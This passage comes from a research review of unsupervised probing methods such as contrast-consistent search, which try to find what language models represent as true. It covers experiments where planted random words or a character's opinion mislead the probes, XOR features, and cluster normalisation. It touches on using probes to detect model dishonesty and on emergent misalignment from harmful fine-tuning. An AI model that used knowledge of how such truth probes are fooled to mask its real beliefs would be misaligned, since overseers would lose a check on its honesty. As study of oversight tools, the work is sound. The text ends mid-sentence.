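The DBpedia result fits the view that these methods return the most salient feature, since truth was the most salient feature there. But that view gives little basis for predicting which feature will be most salient. The same two words were more salient than sentiment but less salient than topic, and the experimenters learned this from plots they had coloured by the true labels. A later replication on other models found weaker effects.

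Logistic regression trained on the true labels did well throughout, including on T5-11B with DBpedia, where the unsupervised methods failed. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the true label was still in the activations. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because they report accuracy on the training data, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit many labels by memorising them. The IMDb plots are more convincing because positive and negative reviews still formed visible clusters within both the "Banana" and "Shed" groups, and the method did not use the labels to find them.

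### An opinion from Alice

In real datasets, stated opinions are much more common than a random word at the end of half the texts, so the second experiment replaced "Banana" with a character's opinion. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gives the review and Alice's opinion of whether it is positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues chose her opinion at random, so it carries no information about the review.

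On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the sentiment. The CCS probes no longer split into groups. The result was similar at every layer tested, and it also held on BoolQ and DBpedia, where the random words had been less effective. The activations grouped mainly by Alice's opinion, with a smaller division by the review's sentiment inside each group.

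One mention of her view was enough to make the methods follow it on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed more. For that model, the experimenters varied the number of sentences stating her view from zero to seven, adding lines such as "She says it's clearly positive", and found that the methods eventually followed her. They used five sentences for their main comparison, and even then some CCS probes found the true label. The effect of repetition is good evidence that salience matters, since the repeated sentences add only emphasis. The need for repetition also makes the problem less worrying in practice, at least for T5-FLAN-XXL, because few ordinary texts repeat one person's verdict five times.

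A newer test suggests that opinions distract more than surface features do. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that adding a sycophancy feature to school mathematics problems lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the added feature was punctuation, and within 2 when it was grammatical tense.

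It is tempting to say that the probes in the second experiment read Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a much simpler feature explains the result equally well. The probe may detect only whether the label at the end of the prompt is the same word as the one in Alice's opinion. For a positive review, the four possible texts are:

| Alice's word | Final word | Do the words match? | Is the final word correct? |
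|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | Yes | Yes |
| positive | negative | No | No |
| negative | positive | No | Yes |
| negative | negative | Yes | No |

Suppose a probe gives 1 to texts in which Alice's word matches the label and 0 to the others. If Alice said "positive", it scores the positive copy 1 and the negative copy 0, so it answers "positive". If she said "negative", the scores reverse. The probe has zero CCS loss and always agrees with Alice, but it doesn't represent her or anyone's belief. The experiment can't rule out such a probe because every version of Alice's opinion on IMDb contains the label word, and in the BoolQ prompts the two words differ only in a capital letter. An opinion worded differently, such as "Alice loved it", would remove the match, but none of the templates has one.

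Varma raised another possibility with Filan. The prompt makes the model more likely to complete the text in Alice's voice, so the probe may reflect only the word that the model is about to predict. This would defeat the purpose of CCS, but it would also mean that the experiment showed nothing about how models represent beliefs.

The wording of the final sentence also differs between the experiments. In the random-word experiment, it states that the sentiment of the review is positive. With Alice in the prompt, it reads "I think it is positive", right after a statement that everyone copies Alice's answers. As a report of the speaker's opinion, this sentence is probably true whenever Alice said "positive", even if the review is scathing. A probe that tracked the truth of the sentence would then match Alice's answer and be counted as distracted.

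These doubts about what the probe found do little to help anyone who wants to classify the reviews. Someone without labels who ran CCS on this dataset would get a classifier for Alice's opinion and might well mistake it for a sentiment classifier.

### An opinion that Alice doesn't state

The third experiment removes the repeated label word. Alice classifies short texts by topic, choosing between two options each time. In the modified prompt, she correctly labels a record as an album, then mislabels two companies. According to the prompt, she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company" and will avoid it again in the next example. The prompt does not include her answer for the final text.

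Half of the final texts are about companies, and the other half cover thirteen other topics. A probe that follows Alice is wrong on the company texts and right on the others, so its overall accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Farquhar and colleagues reported accuracy separately for the two halves, which distinguishes such a probe from one that guesses. They also oriented each probe using only the non-company texts.

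On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer when the topic was companies. The probes did relatively well on the other topics, so they were not failing in general. This is the most interesting result of the four experiments because no single word in the prompt states Alice's answer to the final question, so a probe could not have produced it just by comparing two words.

The top-component method and k-means, however, remained accurate on companies. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the activations formed four clusters, divided both by the correct choice and by whether the text was about a company. They infer that the methods are still sensitive to the change in the prompt, even though their accuracy doesn't show it. This inference is too generous to their thesis, because the clusters show only that the model encodes the distinction. The two methods didn't rely on it,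 and both passed by the measure used in the first two experiments.

Results from the other models give even less support. With T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high for both companies and non-companies. The paper attributes this partly to luck, because the distinction between companies and other topics was the second most prominent grouping and might easily have been the first. It suggests that repeating Alice's attitude would probably have changed the result, but leaves testing this to future work.

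On T5-11B, CCS scored only about 60 per cent on non-company texts and much better on texts about companies, whether or not the prompt included the anti-capitalist Alice. The experimenters concluded that the probe had mostly learned to distinguish companies from everything else. They had unintentionally made this feature prominent by filling half of the dataset with companies, which shows how easily a sampling decision can create a distractor.

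The final line of these prompts, 'Alice says "Choice 2"', is also a statement about Alice, and the prompt has already stated how she will answer. If choice 1 is "Company" and the text is about a company, choice 2 is the wrong topic but correctly predicts what Alice says. The probes that followed Alice's answer may therefore have judged the sentence correctly. Asking for the topic directly, after the same account of Alice's habits, would help separate her answer from the truth of the sentence.

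### Three wordings of the same task

The fourth experiment tests how much CCS and the other methods depend on a choice that any researcher has to make, and it plants no feature. For each TruthfulQA question, the experimenters inserted either a true or a false answer at random and built a contrast pair from the labels "True" and "False".

The default prompt contains only the question, the answer and the request for a label. The "professor" prompt begins with instructions for a Professor Smith to interpret each question literally, avoid common myths and decline to comment unless certain. This passage comes from TruthfulQA, where it made models' answers more truthful. The "literal" prompt keeps the instructions but removes the professor, to check whether the character made the difference.

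On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the literal and professor prompts, particularly for the top-component method and k-means. True and false answers also formed clearer clusters in the activations. Since the literal prompt helped too, the improvement didn't depend on the professor. The effect was less consistent on the other models. Accuracy on T5-11B stayed mostly at chance, while on T5-FLAN-XXL the clearest gain was for k-means with the professor prompt.

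Farquhar and colleagues call the instructions an irrelevant aspect of the prompt and argue that a method that detected knowledge would be unaffected by them. This inference is doubtful because an instruction to disregard myths is relevant to a model that predicts text, since it changes which answers are likely to follow. The model may represent the truth of an answer more strongly after such an instruction, and a probe for truth would then improve. The experiment also includes no measure of distractor accuracy, so it can't show what the probes detected under the default prompt. They might have tracked popular belief, some quirk of the questions, or no particular feature.

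Researchers still have to choose a prompt, and the choice changes the results. The only evident way to tell which prompt works best is to compare accuracies, which requires labels. Using several prompts at once does not obviously solve this problem. Burns and colleagues had done so, but when Farquhar and colleagues compared one template with several on the other three datasets, they saw no major difference.

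### Whose belief could a probe find?

Varma and his coauthors based the experiments with Alice on their argument that language models represent many people's beliefs, all about as consistent as the truth. Varma gave Filan the example of a false claim that Republicans would endorse and Democrats would reject. If the preceding text suggests that the writer is a Republican, the model may represent both whether the claim is true and whether the writer believes it.

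Stricter consistency rules would probably exclude a probe for "Banana" but not one for a sensible person's beliefs, and a more capable model can presumably represent more people, in more detail. The argument also applies to imaginary believers, because an intelligent agent may consider what the world would be like if it were wrong about a claim, and so represent a coherent set of beliefs with the opposite answer. Filan remarked that this looks like an impossibility proof, provided that the model represents both sets of beliefs. None of the experiments settles whether it does.

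Varma saw other possible ways to distinguish truth from opinion. A model might compute what is true before it computes what someone thinks, so earlier layers would favour truth. Or it might represent its own beliefs in a simpler form than those of others. Both ideas rely on the model's structure rather than on logical consistency, and Varma knew of no established structural property that would work. The results for Alice's stated opinion don't support the idea about layers, since the methods followed her opinion at every layer of Chinchilla tested. But if those probes were only matching words, they provide little evidence about the order in which the model computes truth and opinion.

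One critic of the study objected that Chinchilla was the wrong model to search for knowledge of its own. A model trained only to predict human text learns to imitate the many processes that produce such text, including authors, editors and fictional characters. On this view, it has no opinion of its own. The closest equivalent would be a kind of pooled human opinion, which the model adjusts to suit the speaker. If that is correct, Chinchilla has no beliefs to find, and the failure to find them can't count against CCS.

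The best reply is that a text predictor needs a notion of reality as well as opinion. Suppose a mother bakes biscuits, the father secretly eats them all, and the children go to the kitchen expecting to find some. The children all believe there are biscuits, but predicting the next sentence well requires taking into account that the biscuits are gone. Keeping track of one reality and how each character's beliefs differ from it is simpler than learning a separate world for every speaker. The critic accepted much of this, but doubted that a predictor would store facts and widely held beliefs in recognisably different ways.

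So even if a base model has no beliefs in the sense that a person does, it may still represent what is true, which CCS was supposed to find. The objection has more force against the paper's conclusion about dishonesty. Detecting a lie requires finding a difference between what a system says and what that same system holds true, and it is hard to say which system this would be in Chinchilla. Farquhar accepted that the lack of models trained to act as agents was a significant limitation. The study used Chinchilla for technical and organisational reasons, and a new version would compare base and tuned versions of Gemini. Farquhar still expected to find simulated knowledge in the tuned ones.

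For tuned models, researchers can at least specify whose belief they mean. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as the stance that its helpful-assistant persona consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question and discard the question if the assistant disagrees with the accepted truth. This makes the idea testable, but the assistant's belief and the truth always coincide in the remaining data, so a successful probe could be tracking either.

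Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B play characters such as Charles Darwin. They trained linear probes on plain true and false statements, then applied them to falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether, and falsehoods that the character would have rejected. With a system prompt, Llama gave the character's identity in every test answer, yet the probe's scores for the two sorts of falsehood stayed close together. The falsehoods that the character would have believed scored slightly higher for all 15 characters.

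Training can change the probe's scores, but playing a character hardly affects them. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method of character training raised them by 0.12. Training that produced emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful material in one narrow area also behaves badly in many others, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

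The probes separated modern truth from the character's views while the models were speaking in character, which weakens the suggestion that a model represents nothing beyond the speaker it is currently imitating. This doesn't solve the problem with CCS, because Sturgeon and colleagues used labels to find the direction, and an unsupervised method would still have to pick it out from the others. They also caution that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Common misconceptions would be a harder test than long-abandoned science, which modern texts usually describe as mistaken.

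Farquhar and his co-authors also tried to show that CCS can find the beliefs of a political group. They assembled statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs and hoped to get probes that reproduced the mistakes, but the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. The researchers were less confident in their original hypothesis than before the test, though most still gave it a probability of 90 to 95 per cent, and one gave it 75. That seems high for a hypothesis whose most direct test failed and whose best positive evidence is the behaviour of about half the CCS probes on one model.

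Five of the six authors were over 95 per cent confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly in putting any AI alignment strategy into practice, and 70 per cent confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. The difference is reasonable because the theorems and the "Banana" results apply to CCS itself, whereas the case against future methods depends on the argument about simulated speakers, which the experiments support much less.

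## How a word shared by both prompts in a pair can mislead a probe

In the random-word experiment, both copies of a review end in the same word, so it is puzzling that contrast-pair methods could detect that word. The top-component method subtracts one copy's activation from the other's, which should cancel whatever the copies share. A CCS probe that reacted only to "Banana" would give both copies the same score, which the CCS loss penalises.

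Sam Marks, who studies how language models represent true and false statements, raised this objection in an online discussion of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues. Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that the model represents the combination of the word and the appended answer as a separate feature, and that the probe had learned this feature. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, called this claim "absolutely bonkers", ran experiments to refute it, and concluded that Shah was right.

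### A feature that reverses with the answer

The combination is an XOR feature, which is on when exactly one of two other features is on. Here the two features are "ends in Banana" and "the appended answer is negative".

| Appended answer | Final word | Ends in "Banana"? | Answer negative? | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | Yes | No | On |
| negative | Banana | Yes | Yes | Off |
| positive | Shed | No | No | Off |
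| negative | Shed | No | Yes | On |

Suppose a probe gives 1 when the XOR is on and 0 when it is off. For a "Banana" review, the positive copy scores 1 and the negative copy 0. For a "Shed" review, the scores are reversed. Every pair has one score of 1 and one of 0, so the loss is zero, and the probe sorts the reviews perfectly by their final word. This is the probe from Theorem 1, with the random word as $h$. The theorem does not show whether a linear probe could compute such a function from real activations, but it could if the model already has a direction for the XOR.

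Normalisation does not remove that direction, because the XOR is on in half of the positive copies and off in the other half. Subtracting the mean of all the positive copies leaves the difference between the two halves intact.

A small example shows how the word can then win. Let $t$ be $+1$ if the appended answer is "positive" and $-1$ if it is "negative". Let $s$ be the correct answer, coded in the same way, and let $b$ be $+1$ for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed". The product $ts$ is $+1$ when the appended answer is correct, and $tb$ is $+1$ exactly when the XOR in the table is on. Suppose the activation is a sum of four parts, all at right angles:

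$$\phi = t\,\mathbf{a} + b\,\mathbf{w} + ts\,\mathbf{u} + tb\,\mathbf{v}$$

The vector $\mathbf{a}$ encodes the answer word, $\mathbf{w}$ the random word, $\mathbf{u}$ truth and $\mathbf{v}$ the XOR. Let $\mathbf{u}$ have length 1 and $\mathbf{v}$ length 2, and let $s$ and $b$ be balanced and independent. The mean of the positive copies is then $\mathbf{a}$ and that of the negative copies $-\mathbf{a}$, so subtracting the means removes the answer word. Subtracting the negative copy from the positive one cancels $b\,\mathbf{w}$, which is the same in both. This leaves

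$$d = 2s\,\mathbf{u} + 2b\,\mathbf{v}$$

The differences lie at $+2$ or $-2$ along $\mathbf{u}$, a variance of 4, and at $+4$ or $-4$ along $\mathbf{v}$, a variance of 16. The top component therefore runs along $\mathbf{v}$ and separates all the "Banana" reviews from all the "Shed" reviews. Classifying by this component gives a distractor accuracy of 100 per cent and a ground-truth accuracy of 50 per cent. If $\mathbf{v}$ were half as long as $\mathbf{u}$, its variance would be 1 and the top component would track truth, as it did for Chinchilla on DBpedia.

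The example leaves out the division by the spread. If each feature occupied a single number in the activation, dividing each number by its own spread would give truth and the XOR equal variance. Features in real models typically span many numbers, so this rescaling may not make the two variances equal.

Truth is also an XOR, represented by the term $ts$, which combines the appended answer with the review's sentiment, just as $tb$ combines the answer with the random word. Normalising the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews separately removes $tb$ because the word is constant within each group. But normalising positive and negative reviews separately would remove $ts$, and therefore the truth, in the same way. The algebra is the same for both terms, so choosing the groups requires other information.

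The results for Alice's stated opinion may have the same explanation, because whether her word matches the final label is also a product of two features.

### From variance to the two terms of the loss

The variance formula that helped explain why the top-component method and CCS have similar accuracies also shows why the XOR misleads both. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, use it for this purpose. Let $X$ be the position of a pair's positive copy along some direction and $Y$ that of its negative copy. The confidence part of the variance is $E[X^2]+E[Y^2]$ and the consistency part is $-2E[XY]$. The following table applies the formula to the example, giving the random word's own direction $\mathbf{w}$ a length of 3:

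| Direction | $X$ | $Y$ | Confidence part | Consistency part | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, $\mathbf{u}$ | $s$ | $-s$ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| XOR, $\mathbf{v}$ | $2b$ | $-2b$ | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Word alone, $\mathbf{w}$ | $3b$ | $3b$ | 18 | −18 | 0 |

The word's direction has the largest confidence part, but the consistency part cancels it completely. Marks's objection was therefore correct for a probe that detects only the word, no matter how strongly the model represents that word. The XOR, by contrast, does well on both parts.

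Laurito and colleagues conclude that a CCS probe will favour the features that vary most within pairs. This is only roughly true, because a CCS probe maps its scores to the range from 0 to 1. A probe with large enough weights gives outputs close to 0 and 1 along either $\mathbf{u}$ or $\mathbf{v}$, so either direction can bring the loss close to zero. The greater variance of $\mathbf{v}$ lets a probe reach a low loss with smaller weights, but a probe can still learn truth instead. This fits the disagreement among the CCS probes on Chinchilla.

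The derivation also allows for a combination of truth with the random word, written $tsb$ in the notation above. A probe that followed this combination would put positive "Banana" reviews and negative "Shed" reviews in one class and everything else in the other. It would score 50 per cent on both the sentiment and the word. Some CCS probes on Chinchilla matched neither feature, and this combination is one possible reason. Farquhar and colleagues scored their probes only against the sentiment and the word, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

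There is good evidence that activations contain a term like $tb$. When Laurito and colleagues plotted the normalised pair differences for film reviews with random words, the first component separated the reviews by word. Subtraction removes everything the two copies share, apart from a small remainder if normalisation divided them by different spreads. A difference that depends strongly on the word therefore means that the word changed how the model encoded the answer. This explains why the word's effect survives subtraction for these prompts, but it doesn't show that models combine every pair of features this way.

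### Marks's experiments

A linear probe can't normally read an XOR from the two features that make it up. If the four combinations of the features are drawn as the corners of a square, a straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, which is enough for "both are on" (AND) or "at least one is on" (OR). The two corners where the XOR is on are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. To make the XOR readable, the model has to compute a nonlinear function of the two features and store the result along a third direction.

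Marks set out to test the strong claim that whenever a model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even when the XOR has no apparent use. Shah had made a weaker claim, specifically about the random-word experiment, and had guessed that XORs would also appear in other natural settings. If the strong claim were true, models would contain far more features than people had supposed. Three features would give three pairwise XORs and one three-way XOR, for seven features in all, and $N$ features would give a total of $2^N - 1$.

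Marks paired 1,500 statements, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", with their negations, and put "Alice:" before both texts in half of the pairs and "Bob:" before both texts in the rest. Each text had three features: the name, the presence of "not", and whether the statement was true. Marks ran the texts through LLaMA-2-13B, took the activations at the final full stop in layer 14, and trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the statements. The combination of "Alice" and "not" has no evident meaning, so computing it should be of little use to the model.

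On the remaining 20 per cent, probes could nevertheless classify this XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Marks then subtracted separate means from the negated and unnegated statements, which is equivalent to normalisation in CCS. Probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its XOR with "Alice". Marks also moved the names to the end of the statements, and in another test added "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" to random text. The XOR probes were again perfect or nearly perfect.

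The right baseline for these results is 75 per cent, because a probe for "at least one is on" agrees with the XOR in three of the four combinations. When Marks scrambled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but did no better than this baseline on their XOR. A large network with this architecture therefore doesn't automatically produce the XOR.

Readers questioned the size of the dataset. Some probes on the scrambled model scored well below 50 per cent, which should not happen with large independent samples. Marks traced this to splitting a small balanced dataset. If statements about India happen to be true more often than false in the training part, they must be false more often in the test part, so a probe that learns the accidental pattern does worse than guessing. This flaw lowers scores, so it can't explain the nearly perfect ones. Marks reran the test on 10,000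 inputs, mainly to check that scores no longer fell far below chance. The probe then did badly at detecting whether the text contained "true" or "false", perhaps because the activations came from the word after it. Marks thought a proper test would need clearly readable features that don't depend on single words.

Other attempts gave weaker results. One reader used a different model and combined the Alice and Bob prefix with the sentiment of 100,000 Amazon reviews. Probes classified each feature with over 90 per cent accuracy but reached at most 75 per cent on the XOR, no better than the baseline. The reader had low confidence in this preliminary result. *geometry-of-truth*, a project based on a modified version of the code behind Marks's datasets, was meant to track whether the claim held as the Pythia models trained. According to one reply, accuracy for Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded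 75 per cent only in the last layer and at one point in training. Together, these tests support the claim about XORs for short, uniform texts in a fairly large model, but not for arbitrary features in every model.

### How a model could come to represent XORs

Marks thought the likeliest explanation was that probes assemble the XOR from other features that the model has a reason to compute. Suppose a model represents "first name Michael", "last name Jordan" and, because it is useful, "Michael Jordan". Coding each feature as 0 or 1, a probe can then calculate

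$$\text{XOR}(A,B) = A + B - 2\,\text{AND}(A,B)$$

A model may have no dedicated feature for the AND of an arbitrary pair such as "Alice" and "not". A probe could still combine many features that each correlate slightly with the AND. Marks was surprised that such noisy signals could add up to nearly perfect accuracy.

A simpler explanation from the replies is that the model encodes one feature slightly differently depending on the other. Code both features as $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose the model writes $A$ along $\mathbf{m}+\boldsymbol\delta$ when $B$ is on and along $\mathbf{m}-\boldsymbol\delta$ when it is off. The contribution of $A$ is then

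$$A(\mathbf{m}+B\boldsymbol\delta) = A\,\mathbf{m} + AB\,\boldsymbol\delta$$

The second term is the XOR, up to its sign. It can arise as a side effect of other computation, and one possible source is attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. If some heads carry both features, the presence of one can reduce how much those heads contribute to the other. In the random-word experiment, the XOR would appear if the model encoded "positive" slightly differently when "Banana" follows it.

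If this explanation is right, XOR directions should have low variance, as they do in Marks's plots. "Not" appeared along the first principal component and the speaker's name along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component. A test with random networks, reported in the replies, suggests that the input must also contain many copies of each feature, because XORs became readable after ten random layers only when it did.

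Shah argued that some XORs are also useful. To judge whether "No" is a correct reply, a model must combine the "No" with the truth of the preceding claim, and handling the word "not" requires a similar operation. A model that has learned this operation may apply it more widely than necessary. Another reply suggested, more generally, that early layers compute many combinations before the model has enough context to determine which it will need. Usefulness is a good explanation for XORs that involve "not" or an appended answer, which are the ones that matter for CCS, but a poor one for the XOR of "true" and "banana".

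*Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* (Newgas, 2025) shows how XORs can arise as a by-product in a small trained network. The network had to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, with only a few inputs on at a time. It had too few neurons to give each pair its own, so it learned to use every neuron for every pair. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to whether each input raises or lowers their activity. The first four rows below give the activity Newgas lists for each group, ignoring interference from the other inputs. The last two rows, worked out from that activity, give the weights a probe needs to read the XOR or the first input alone.

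| Inputs (first, second) | Both raise it | First raises, second lowers | Second raises, first lowers | Both lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Weights for XOR* | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | −13.3 |
| *Weights for first input* | 4 | 2.7 | −4 | −2.7 |

The XOR weights give $0.15 \times 6.7 \approx 1$ with inputs 1 and 0, and 0 when both inputs are on. The network learned only to compute ANDs, but a probe can read any yes-or-no function of the two inputs from the same neurons. The XOR weight vector is about 2.4 times as long as the one for the first input. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so Newgas predicts that training will tend to favour the plain feature over the XOR. The result comes from a toy network, and Newgas notes that there is no solid example of such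 a circuit in a real language model.

One reply to Marks used a theorem by Forster to show that making every XOR of $n$ independent features linearly readable takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, which would be too few for 25 features. Models surely represent more features than that, so they cannot make every XOR linearly readable, as the most extreme version of the claim would require. Shah expected XORs of three or more features to be much rarer than pairwise ones, since they would be less useful and less likely to arise by accident.

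### Supervised probes when the distractor never changes

If XORs were as prominent as plain features, supervised probes would have a serious problem even with perfectly labelled data. Let $y$ be $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones. Let $b$ be an unrelated feature that is always $+1$ in the training data, for instance because every statement is about geography. A constant feature normally can't affect a probe, because it doesn't help to separate the classes. But while $b$ is constant, the product $yb$ is identical to $y$, so truth and its XOR with the topic fit the labels equally well. This is a case of what Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

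Logistic regression does not have to choose between the two directions and will use both. If truth has strength $\alpha$ along its own direction and the XOR has strength $\beta$ along another at right angles, the probe weights them in those proportions. Its scores are then

$$y(\alpha^2+\beta^2) \;\text{ when } b=+1, \qquad y(\alpha^2-\beta^2) \;\text{ when } b=-1$$

If truth and the XOR have equal strength, the score is zero for every new text with $b=-1$, and the probe does no better than chance. Marks pointed out that almost any change of data would then break a probe, since some feature always differs between training and test. But if truth has strength 2 and the XOR strength 1, the score falls only from 5 to 3 and every answer stays correct, whereas reversing the strengths would make every answer wrong.

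Probes often work on new data, getting gradually worse as the data become less similar to what they were trained on. In Marks's experiment, a truth probe trained only on Alice's statements worked fine on Bob's, although the activations contained XORs involving the name. So an XOR usually isn't represented as strongly as truth itself. Transfer from unnegated to negated statements was much less successful. There, the XOR of the sentence's truth and the presence of "not" tells whether the city really is in the country named. That is useful for a model to represent strongly, and unnegated statements can't distinguish it from the truth of the sentence because the two always match.

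Marks and Shah disagreed about how new this problem is. Shah saw an ordinary spurious correlation, in which the XOR happens to match the label during training. Marks accepted this description but thought XORs were harder to deal with. A researcher can balance a dataset for the names of countries or for a character's opinions, but not for every yes-or-no combination of every feature. Marks added that such combinations might explain some of CCS's original success on small models. A probe could classify many film reviews correctly by detecting whether a word such as "great" appears with the label "positive", without tracking truth in general.

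Supervised probes are partly protected because the plain truth feature is usually more prominent than its XORs. Contrast-pair methods lose this protection before training begins. Subtracting the means removes the answer word, and comparing the two copies cancels every feature of the review, including its sentiment. Only features that depend on the appended answer remain, so an XOR that explains little of the variance in the full activations can explain most of it in the pair differences.

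## Replication on other models and normalisation within clusters

Normalising the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews separately would remove the misleading XOR, but only a researcher who already knew about the two words could form those groups. Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation (Cluster-Norm), which uses a clustering algorithm to find the groups in the activations. To test it, they repeated the planted-distractor experiments on Mistral-7B and five other open models, all much smaller than Chinchilla.

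### How cluster normalisation works

The method adds two steps to the usual preparation of contrast pairs:

1. Collect the activations of both copies as usual. For Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues used layer 24, three-quarters of the way through the network.
2. Average the two activations, which gives one vector per question.
3. Group these averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions of points. It chooses the number of clusters itself, which helps when nobody knows how many distractors there are. The smallest cluster allowed had five members.
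4. Normalise the positive and negative copies separately, as usual, but within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset.
5. Train CCS or the top-component method on the result.

Averaging the pair is meant to keep the clustering from removing truth. In the earlier worked example, $t$ stood for the appended answer, $b$ for the random word and $s$ for the correct answer, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$. Add a part $s\,\mathbf{c}$ for the sentiment of the review itself, which both copies share:

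$$\phi = t\,\mathbf{a} + b\,\mathbf{w} + s\,\mathbf{c} + ts\,\mathbf{u} + tb\,\mathbf{v}$$

Every term containing $t$ has opposite signs in the two copies and cancels in the average, which leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\phi(x^+)+\phi(x^-)\right] = b\,\mathbf{w} + s\,\mathbf{c}$$

The truth term $ts\,\mathbf{u}$ is gone, but the random word can still form clusters. If the clusters follow the word, subtracting the means of each cluster removes the XOR term.

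Laurito and colleagues describe the clustering as effectively blind to truth. They also list the underlying assumption, that the averages contain no information related to knowledge, as a possible limitation. The term $s\,\mathbf{c}$ shows why it matters. A review's sentiment determines which label is correct, and it survives averaging just as the random word does. What normalisation leaves in the pair differences depends on which of the two shapes the clusters:

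| What the clusters follow | Pair difference after subtracting the means | What a probe can find |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary normalisation) | $2s\,\mathbf{u} + 2b\,\mathbf{v}$ | Truth or the word |
| The random word | $2s\,\mathbf{u}$ | Truth |
| The review's sentiment | $2b\,\mathbf{v}$ | The word |
| Both, in four clusters | 0 | Neither |

The method therefore works only if the distractor is prominent in the averages and the correct answer is not. Very small clusters are also risky. Five reviews drawn at random from a balanced dataset all have the same sentiment one time in 16, and normalising such a cluster removes all information about truth from it.

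Cluster normalisation can leave one distractor in place even when the clusters follow the word perfectly. If the model also represents $tsb$, the combination of truth with the word, normalisation does not remove it. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge this and count such features as related to knowledge, but a probe that followed $tsb$ would do no better than chance on sentiment.

### Results with random words

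The table gives the probes' accuracy, in per cent, on the true sentiment of film reviews for Mistral-7B. Laurito and colleagues trained 50 probes in each setting on 70 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest.

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
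| Stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Stated opinion | Top component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The random-word effect replicated on Mistral-7B, so it is not specific to Chinchilla, which is unreleased. With ordinary normalisation, all the CCS probes on Mistral-7B were at chance on sentiment and accurate on the random word, whereas only some of the probes on Chinchilla had learned the word.

Cluster normalisation helped a great deal here. The direction in which the pair differences varied most now separated the reviews by sentiment instead of by word, as expected from the algebra for clusters that follow the word. Normalisation also usually improved unsupervised methods on the other five models and at all four layers tested.

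After cluster normalisation, the CCS probes still misclassified 23 per cent of reviews, nearly four times the supervised probe's 6 per cent. Mistral-7B was 86 per cent accurate when the researchers asked it for the sentiment, which is better than either unsupervised probe. That comparison favours the model, because the random word comes after the label and so was absent from prompts that asked the model to produce the label. Still, cluster normalisation repaired damage from the distractor but did not yet make the probes more accurate than the model's answers.

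Part of the gap may come from how the researchers scored the probes. They used cluster normalisation only in training and ordinary normalisation on the test data, because they wanted a probe that would also work on questions from outside the training clusters. The XOR is therefore still present in the test activations, and a probe whose direction overlaps with it even slightly will make errors that did not show up in training.

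### Weaker effects of opinions

Alice's stated opinion affected probes on Mistral-7B differently than Farquhar and colleagues reported. When the prompt included her opinion, most CCS probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, but only a few probes predicted her opinion instead. On the other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, though less than in the original study.

This makes the improvement from 56 to 77 per cent harder to interpret. Laurito and colleagues attribute it to the removal of Alice's opinion, but most of the probes had not learned her opinion. They may have learned a combination of her opinion and truth, or some other feature that happened to differ between clusters. The top-component method gained only one point, which adds to the doubt. If her opinion had been the most salient difference within the pairs and the clusters had removed it, this method should have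 improved the most, as it did with random words. Comparing the clusters with Alice's answers would show whether HDBSCAN had found her opinion.

Averaged over the six models, cluster normalisation still tended to help with stated opinions, but less than with random words. Phi-2's probes, however, got worse after cluster normalisation. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this may be because Phi-2 is less capable. Clusters that partly followed sentiment would also make the probes worse.

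The implied opinion of the anti-capitalist Alice, who avoids the answer "company", did not distract the probes. Laurito and colleagues tried this experiment on three models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate on company texts even with ordinary normalisation. A few were near chance, but none came close to zero accuracy, which would have meant that they tracked Alice's opinion. The top-component method classified every company text correctly.

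Laurito and colleagues think model size is the likeliest reason, as Mistral-7B has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and may represent Alice's attitude less clearly. The weak result for T5-FLAN-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, fits this explanation. But the smaller models did pick up her habit, because it changed their own answers. The table shows how often they chose the correct topic when asked directly:

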